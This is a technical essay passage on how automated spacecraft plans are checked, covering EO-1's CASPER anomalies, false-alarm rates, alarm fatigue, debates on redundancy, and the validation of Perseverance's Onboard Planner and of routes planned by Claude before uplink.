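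The anomaly on 31 January 2005 began when operators made an unscheduled contact with the satellite and switched on its transceiver by hand, outside CASPER's plan. CASPER's model only allowed the transceiver to go from off to on or from on to off. The next planned contact included a command to turn it on. Because the transceiver was already on, CASPER found a conflict and deleted that contact.

The operators switched the transceiver off at the end of their session, so the conflict disappeared hours before the deleted contact was due. CASPER did not put the contact back, because adding a goal too close to its scheduled time was risky. The spacecraft then failed to start the command sequence that the mission's planners had requested. This was a significant loss because there were so few contacts each day.

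The team removed this constraint as well. Tran and colleagues admit that this was not ideal, but the team had decided that it posed no risk to the spacecraft. They also suggest that CASPER could wait longer before resolving a conflict, in case it goes away. This work was still experimental and did not fly on EO-1.

On 26 February 2005, SCL missed a confirmation and repeated its command to close a camera cover. This was harmless because telling a closed cover to close has no effect. If the command had toggled the cover instead, the repeat would have reopened it. The researchers propose using two measurements where they exist. Hyperion's cover, for example, had one for whether it was open or closed and another for how far it had opened.

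These four cases show that an extra check can do harm even when there is no bad command to block. In these incidents, the two constraints that the team removed had done only harm. The cases don't show that EO-1's checks did more harm than good overall, because the researchers chose incidents where something had visibly gone wrong, and a check that correctly blocked a bad command might have been left out. The harm was also small compared with the loss of an instrument.

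### Why most alarms can be false

A good checker can still produce mostly false alarms if unsafe commands are rare. Let u be the fraction of sequences that are unsafe, d the fraction of those that the checker catches, and f the fraction of safe sequences that it refuses. The probability that a refused sequence is actually unsafe is

du / (du + f(1 − u)).

Suppose a mission checks 10,000 sequences, and the checker catches 90 percent of the unsafe ones and rejects 1 percent of the safe ones.

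| | Planner with 1 unsafe sequence in 1,000 | Planner with 1 unsafe sequence in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sequences | 10 | 1 |
| Unsafe sequences caught, on average | 9 | 0.9 |
| Safe sequences refused | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 8.3% | 0.9% |

The same checker looks much worse with the better planner. Operators would see about 100 refusals and probably find at most one that was justified, so they could naturally conclude that the checker is useless.

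Whether the checker is worth keeping depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the better planner, the checker wrongly rejects about 111 safe sequences for every unsafe one it catches. If each false rejection loses one image, the checker is worth keeping as long as an unsafe sequence would lose more than about 111 images. A sequence that burned out an instrument that could have taken thousands more images would lose far more than that.

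If fault protection would stop nine in ten of the unsafe sequences that the checker catches, the checker prevents damage only a tenth as often. It is then worthwhile only if an unsafe sequence that got past fault protection would lose the mission more than about 1,100 images. A checker could still be justified for an instrument early in its life, but perhaps not for one that the mission plans to retire next month.

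Reducing f is usually the most useful improvement. A rule that compares two command times may almost never refuse a safe sequence, whereas a rule that relies on an uncertain forecast of temperature or battery charge may do so often. Small rates also add up across rules. If each of LADEE's 31 active rules had independently refused one safe sequence in 1,000, the checker would have refused about 3 percent of safe sequences. A mission could let its most precise rules block commands and have the others only issue warnings, if someone has time to read them.

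### Learning to ignore warnings

Operators can also make a checker less effective by dismissing its warnings too readily. *Command Errors* describes how missions with a lot to lose tend to choose checks that catch as many errors as possible, even though these checks raise more false alarms. Operators then have to go through long lists of warnings and mark most of them as normal. After a while, they may dismiss a familiar warning without noticing that the situation has changed.

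The guide's example comes from the Curiosity rover. Before an update to the rover's flight software, the ground system falsely warned that some sequences were written for the wrong version. After the update, the same warnings were correct, but they looked just like the ones operators had learned to dismiss.

Organisations sometimes turn off a warning system because of nuisance alarms. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. Guam's air traffic radar had a system to warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but the US aviation authority had disabled most of it for this reason. US investigators found that this contributed to the accident.

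EO-1's team handled its false alarms better, because it investigated each one and removed only the constraint at fault. Other missions can do the same, but not every false alarm has a simple fix. If operators have to keep dismissing a warning, they could record the condition that makes it harmless. In the Curiosity example, that would be the rover's software version, and the ground system could cancel the dismissal automatically when the version changed.

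An onboard checker keeps blocking commands however many alarms it raises, but frustrated operators may widen its limits or switch it off. A planner can add to the alarms by sending slightly different versions of the same rejected plan, so that one disagreement about a rule produces dozens of them. Grouping the alarms by rule would make it easier for operators to see that they all come from the same disagreement.

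### Can redundancy make a system less safe?

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied nuclear weapons accidents, argues that adding safeguards can make a system more dangerous. He gives three main reasons.

An extra safeguard can cause an accident. In 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit after a metal plate, which the designers had added late in the project as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Redundancy also contributed to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, because the fatal correction was an attempt to make two redundant control systems match.

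People may also do less careful work if they know that someone else will check it, which Sagan calls social shirking. The engineers who build a planner's domain model might skip a tedious review because they expect the checker to catch any mistakes, while the checker's developers might assume that the planner rarely makes any.

His third reason is that an organisation may use a new safeguard to justify taking more risk. A mission with a checker might let its planner schedule Hyperion for 18 minutes and 50 seconds after previously stopping at 17 minutes. Similarly, before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, some of those who recommended launching in cold weather relied partly on a second rubber seal to work if the first failed, but both failed.

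Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and even junior crew members can stop one if they see a danger. The researchers considered these overlapping checks an important reason such dangerous work had so few accidents.

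Sagan responds to this kind of evidence by arguing that many organisations learn less well than the optimists assume, partly because they have incentives to hide their mistakes. Spacecraft teams also get less practice than a carrier's crew, which handles many landings a day and quickly finds out when a check has failed. A spacecraft team may go years without an unsafe sequence, so its members have little chance to learn whether they would notice one.

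Shirking and extra risk would have to be quite severe to cancel out a good checker's benefits. In the earlier example of ten unsafe plans, the checker coded from the written flight rules let 3.35 through, so the planner's error rate would have to triple before the mission was worse off than with no checker. The checker that copied the planner's model let 6.2 through, so an increase of just over 60 percent would be enough. Sagan's argument is therefore much stronger against a checker that adds little protection but makes everyone feel safe.

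This argument is also stronger against a second human reviewer than against a second program. A program applies the same test to the ten-thousandth sequence as to the first, although its developers can still be careless. A mission that relies on human reviewers can measure how careful they are by occasionally planting an error in a practice sequence, as Feather did when he tested the planchecker. The reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when, and the ground system must prevent practice sequences from ever reaching the spacecraft.

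## How Perseverance's plans are checked today

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has followed plans from two different kinds of planner. Since 5 October 2023, the rover's Onboard Planner software has scheduled each activity within constraints that the ground team sends. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude planned the routes for two drives, but its method did not guarantee that they would obey the flight rules.

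### Replanning during the day

Perseverance originally followed a master sequence that fixed the time of every activity, nap and heating period. Operators couldn't predict exactly how long a drive would take or how cold the motors would be, so they allowed extra time and energy for everything. Curiosity ran the same way, and Parjan and Gaines report in *In OBP We Trust* that its activities came in 28 percent under their predictions on average.

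The ground team now sends up a plan file instead. For each activity, it gives a priority, an expected duration, a range of allowed start times, the power needed, the parts that must be warm, and any activities that must come first. The Onboard Planner takes the activities in order of priority and does the following for each one:

1. It starts with the allowed start times.
2. It rules out times that would break a constraint, for instance because another activity is using the same equipment or the battery would run too low.
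3. It picks one of the remaining times and schedules any heating and time awake that the activity needs.
4. It moves on to the next activity and never goes back to change an earlier choice.

Suppose a 30-minute observation may start between 12:00 and 14:00, and the planner has already scheduled a more important drive from 12:20 to 13:10. The rover can't do both at once, so the observation has to wait until the drive ends. Its camera needs 40 minutes of heating, which would take too much power during the drive, so the earliest start is 13:50. If the drive ends 15 minutes late, the observation can't start until 14:05, and the planner drops it. A planner that could revise its choices might have put the observation before the drive.

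The designers accepted this weakness because the rover's computer runs at only 133 megahertz and must also handle about 90 other tasks. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that generating a new schedule takes six seconds on average.

A second program, the plan controller, runs about once a second and starts the activities. It can start one early if the rover is idle, or delay one if a motor is still too cold. When an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than expected, the planner makes a new schedule. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 scheduling runs per Martian day, with an average of about 16. Nobody on the ground can review the exact timeline in advance, because the rover keeps changing it during the day.

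The team first planned to simulate many possible versions of each day and prevent the bad ones, which Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) call "simulate the multiverse" in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*. In practice, the team simulates the most likely version and reacts to real problems. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the constraints leave few ways for a day to go. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, and the instruments on the mast can't run while the arm is placing a tool. Their argument seems reasonable for the order of activities, but simulating one day is less useful for finding out what happens if a motor is much colder than predicted.

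### Which rules the planner enforces

The planner shares the work of protecting the rover with other flight software. The table is based on Gaines's account.

| Rule | What the Onboard Planner does | Other protection on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Activities that need the same equipment must not overlap | Schedules them at different times | Separate software checks constraints and settles conflicts over equipment |
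| The battery must not run too low | Predicts its charge and schedules naps | Fault monitors watch the charge and the power draw |
| Motors and instruments must be warm enough | Schedules heating | Fault monitors watch temperatures |
| The rover must not sleep through a contact with Earth | Requests sleep between activities | The program that handles all sleep requests checks them against the contact times |

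Gaines notes that the same protections guard against human command errors. As on EO-1, the flight software gives the planner no special trust.

An independent checker would be redundant only if the planner's model contained every flight rule, and the Onboard Planner's model was never meant to. When Perseverance landed, the mission had about 800 flight rules. Software checked about 60 of them, and Hazelrig and colleagues describe the rest of the checking as heavily manual, with each team handling its own. These figures date from before the planner took over, and the mission may have automated more rules since. But the planner deals only with things like timing, power, heat, data and shared equipment. It carries out a drive by starting a command sequence that the ground team has prepared, and the plan file describes the drive by properties such as its duration and power. If a command inside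 the sequence broke a flight rule, the planner could still produce a correct schedule for the drive.

Some hardware also needs rules that go against the planner's usual behaviour. The Onboard Planner normally saves energy by letting the rover sleep between activities. But Waldram (2025) explains in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that turning the sample-handling arm's heater on and off puts extra load on the arm, which could trip the fault protection or damage hardware. Operators therefore have to force the rover to stay awake across several activities. If they forgot, nothing in the planner would prevent it from scheduling sleep between them.

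### What testing found

The test campaign began in October 2021, when Perseverance was already working on Mars under the old system. EO-1's testers had mostly varied whole scenarios, but Reich and Chien judged this would not be enough for a rover, whose surroundings and activities are less predictable. Their team mainly tested one capability at a time, such as heating or waking up. Parjan and Gaines report that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements.

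In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. An engineer made A fail partway through, and the planner correctly dropped C. Two later activities still ran, because their constraints allowed for C either finishing or never being scheduled. Another test covered references to an activity that doesn't exist. If B may run only when X has not been scheduled, and X isn't in the current plan or the last two, the software treats the condition as false and B doesn't run. Logically the condition should be true, since a missing X hasn't been scheduled, but X may be missing because someone typed the wrong activity number, and skipping B is usually safer than guessing.

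Scripts ran the tests, and engineers then searched the warnings and telemetry for anything they couldn't explain. They presented the results at a review before counting a requirement as met. So people did much of the work that the planchecker had done for Remote Agent.

The team also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out and ran them with the new planner. Because it had so much real data, the team dropped formal Monte Carlo tests, which would have repeated scenarios many times with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Real plans represent ordinary days well, but they are less likely than Monte Carlo tests to include rare combinations like the one that caused the Remote Agent bug, which its testers found by luck.

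Analysis of the scheduling algorithm proved that it always finishes, because each part processes a limited amount of input. This rules out an endless search but not a bad schedule.

Testing of the first release revealed 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones involved heating. Heating is complicated because the time needed depends on when it starts, neighbouring activities can share it, and it may continue while the rover sleeps. The planner simplifies this by assuming that temperatures stay constant for ten minutes at a time.

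The team handled some software anomalies with workarounds, such as a new flight rule for operators to follow, instead of correcting them. The planner's defects therefore added to the rules that someone else had to enforce, which is evidence against the claim that the planner makes flight-rule checks redundant. If the mission had dropped those checks when the planner arrived, it would have lost its protection against these known bugs.

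The Perseverance team then tested the planner on Mars in three steps between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner had control for about 30 minutes and ran dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and contacts with Earth, and the third was a full day of real work. Even after the planner took over in October, ground tools added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) say this extra work was worthwhile for building trust. The team has never switched on some of the planner's features, because their benefits did not justify the effort of testing and supporting them.

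### What people check before uplink

Operators enter the constraints for each activity in a planning tool. A ground scheduler called Copilot then builds a predicted timeline, and another tool explains why any activity did not fit. Next, a simulator called SSim checks the plan file, generates a schedule, and simulates the day, including any rescheduling. It produces output for people to review. The team also checks flight rules and handles requests to waive them. Tables of heating data still need a manual review, which Waldram describes as prone to operator error.

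Copilot uses the same underlying algorithms as the Onboard Planner, and SSim is built from real flight software. This helps them predict the rover's behaviour, since a simulator with a different scheduling method would often get the day's schedule wrong. But if the planner miscalculated the heating time for a camera, SSim would probably make the same mistake and show no problem.

The tools are better at catching errors in the plan file, such as a drive with the wrong duration, because people can see the effect on the predicted timeline. But the tools could still miss a wrong entry in the activity dictionary, which Copilot and the rover both rely on to determine which activities can run at the same time. Waldram lists such errors in the ground model among the causes of anomalies.

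SSim also has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge, while the rover measures them. A plan can therefore pass the simulation and still have problems if the day is colder than predicted. The plan controller and fault monitors check the actual conditions.

The team listed problems with the SSim simulation that left "an open vulnerability in command validation" among its possible reasons for going back to the old system. It was evidently not willing to rely on the planner's constraints alone.

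#### Letting the rover settle a doubtful case

The ground power model is conservative, so it can reject activities that the rover has enough energy for. In March 2025, the mission was still using three power models that it had not reconciled. Operators can mark an activity as optional instead of loosening the ground limit. The ground power model then excludes that activity, and the planner runs it only if the rover turns out to have enough time and energy.

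*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days in which 96 percent of these optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the other activities. Hazelrig and colleagues say that optional activities tend to run even when the ground model would have found too little energy for them. The early check rejected safe activities because it had to rely on a forecast. The mission reduced these false rejections by leaving the decision to a later check that uses the measured battery charge. This works only because the planner and the fault monitors still protect the battery.

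### The planner's record

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, with 10,688 scheduling runs and 11,864 activities that operators had requested. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) puts the totals by December 2025 at over 400 plans and over 700 Martian days. The mission has gone back to the old system while the Sun blocked communication with Mars and during software updates, but not because of an anomaly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported that the planner had raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent.

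Between October 2023 and March 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports, and 25 of them broadly concerned the new planning system. Six of those 25 involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes the equivalent of one and a half of the six to the planner's software, three and a half to flaws in the heating data, and one to a ground process. These numbers are small, but as on EO-1, the information people gave the planner caused more problems than its code did.

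Gaines counts five reports that involved flaws in the planner's software, and the mission lost an activity in only two of them. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity. In the other, operators activated a plan in an unusual way, and the rover rejected the file. Neither failure produced a dangerous command.

Waldram also says that the mission filed far more reports about problems caught on the ground, including in SSim, than about problems on the rover. This is the best available evidence that the checks before uplink are worth doing. It would be stronger if we knew how many of the problems caught on the ground could have harmed the rover, and how many the flight software would have stopped anyway.

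### Two drives planned by Claude

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, fixed points where the rover starts a new set of instructions. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

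The Onboard Planner rules out start times that break its constraints, but Claude had no comparable step for ruling out unsafe waypoints. Claude's review of its own work may have improved the route, but it was not an independent check because Claude could easily miss the same hazard twice.

The engineers ran the commands through a simulation the mission uses every day. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards. The number of variables does not show how good the check was, because a simulation can model every motor in detail and still overestimate how firm the sand is.

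Human planners made that kind of mistake in autumn 2024. Maimone, Verma and colleagues write in *Roving on the Edge* that the team expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, which looked much like ground that rovers had crossed before. Nobody had recognised from the images how loose the surface was, but the rover's slip limits stopped many drives early when the wheels slipped too much.

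After the simulation, the rover's drivers reviewed Claude's routes and made minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The drivers had ground-level images that Claude had not seen, which showed the ripples more clearly, and they divided the route there more finely than Claude had. If they had looked only at the orbital images, they might well have approved that part of the route unchanged.

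JPL gives a different impression by saying that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, though JPL may have meant only the orbital data. Anthropic's version is more believable on this point because it is more specific and makes the company's own product look slightly less capable.

#### Protection between the waypoints

Perseverance's AutoNav system also protected the rover during the drives. It maps the ground ahead with stereo cameras, steers around obstacles between waypoints, and avoids keep-out zones that human drivers mark in advance. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths. AutoNav could therefore have corrected some badly placed waypoints, although it can't map far enough ahead to avoid every dead end. The Onboard Planner was also in regular use by then, so it probably set the drives' start times, while Claude's waypoints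 determined the route.

Drivers sometimes have to relax the onboard checks. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its cameras could not measure how far it had moved, and its fault protection stopped two drives because of false alarms. For the next drive, the team replaced that protection with a looser check that required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They based this limit on the rover's mechanical design, which allows it to free itself even if its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

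#### After the demonstration

The engineers estimated that using Claude would halve route-planning time. If it does and review takes as long as before, review will make up a larger share of the work, and managers will be more tempted to cut it.

NASA appears not to have announced any more drives of this kind by late 2026. In August, Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that the agency was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes.

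### Where the review takes place

Perseverance's team reviewed Claude's routes much as it would review a human driver's, by simulating the finished commands and having experts look at them before uplink. For the Onboard Planner, reviewers now check the planner's software, the activity dictionary, the plan file and a simulation of the likely day instead of finished commands.

Timing is a simpler explanation than greater trust for why the mission reviews the Onboard Planner's commands less closely than Claude's. Claude finished its route on Earth, where people could read it, but the Onboard Planner makes most of its schedules on Mars, after the last chance to review them.

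Neither planner's success shows how much the checks contributed. The chance of harm is again a product, p × m, where p is the chance that a planner produces an unsafe plan and m the chance that every later check misses it. If n plans cause no harm, and each is an independent trial, we can be 95 percent confident that

p × m ≤ 3/n, approximately.

If none of the Onboard Planner's 10,688 scheduling runs led to harm, p × m is at most about one in 3,600. That limit is equally consistent with a planner that never makes an unsafe schedule, paired with checks that do nothing, and a planner that makes one unsafe schedule in 100, paired with checks that catch at least 97 percent of them. For Claude, two safe drives are very little evidence, because the exact version of the formula allows a failure rate of up to 78 percent, even with all the checks in place.

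The mission could learn more about p from data it already collects. Perseverance sends back snapshots of its schedules, along with the conditions at the start and end of each scheduling run. Engineers who had not worked on the planner could write a simple checker from the flight rules and run it on those snapshots. The checker would count the schedules that broke a rule, including any that caused no harm because another safeguard prevented it or the rover replanned in time. Its false alarms could not interrupt the rover's work, since it would run on Earth after the fact.
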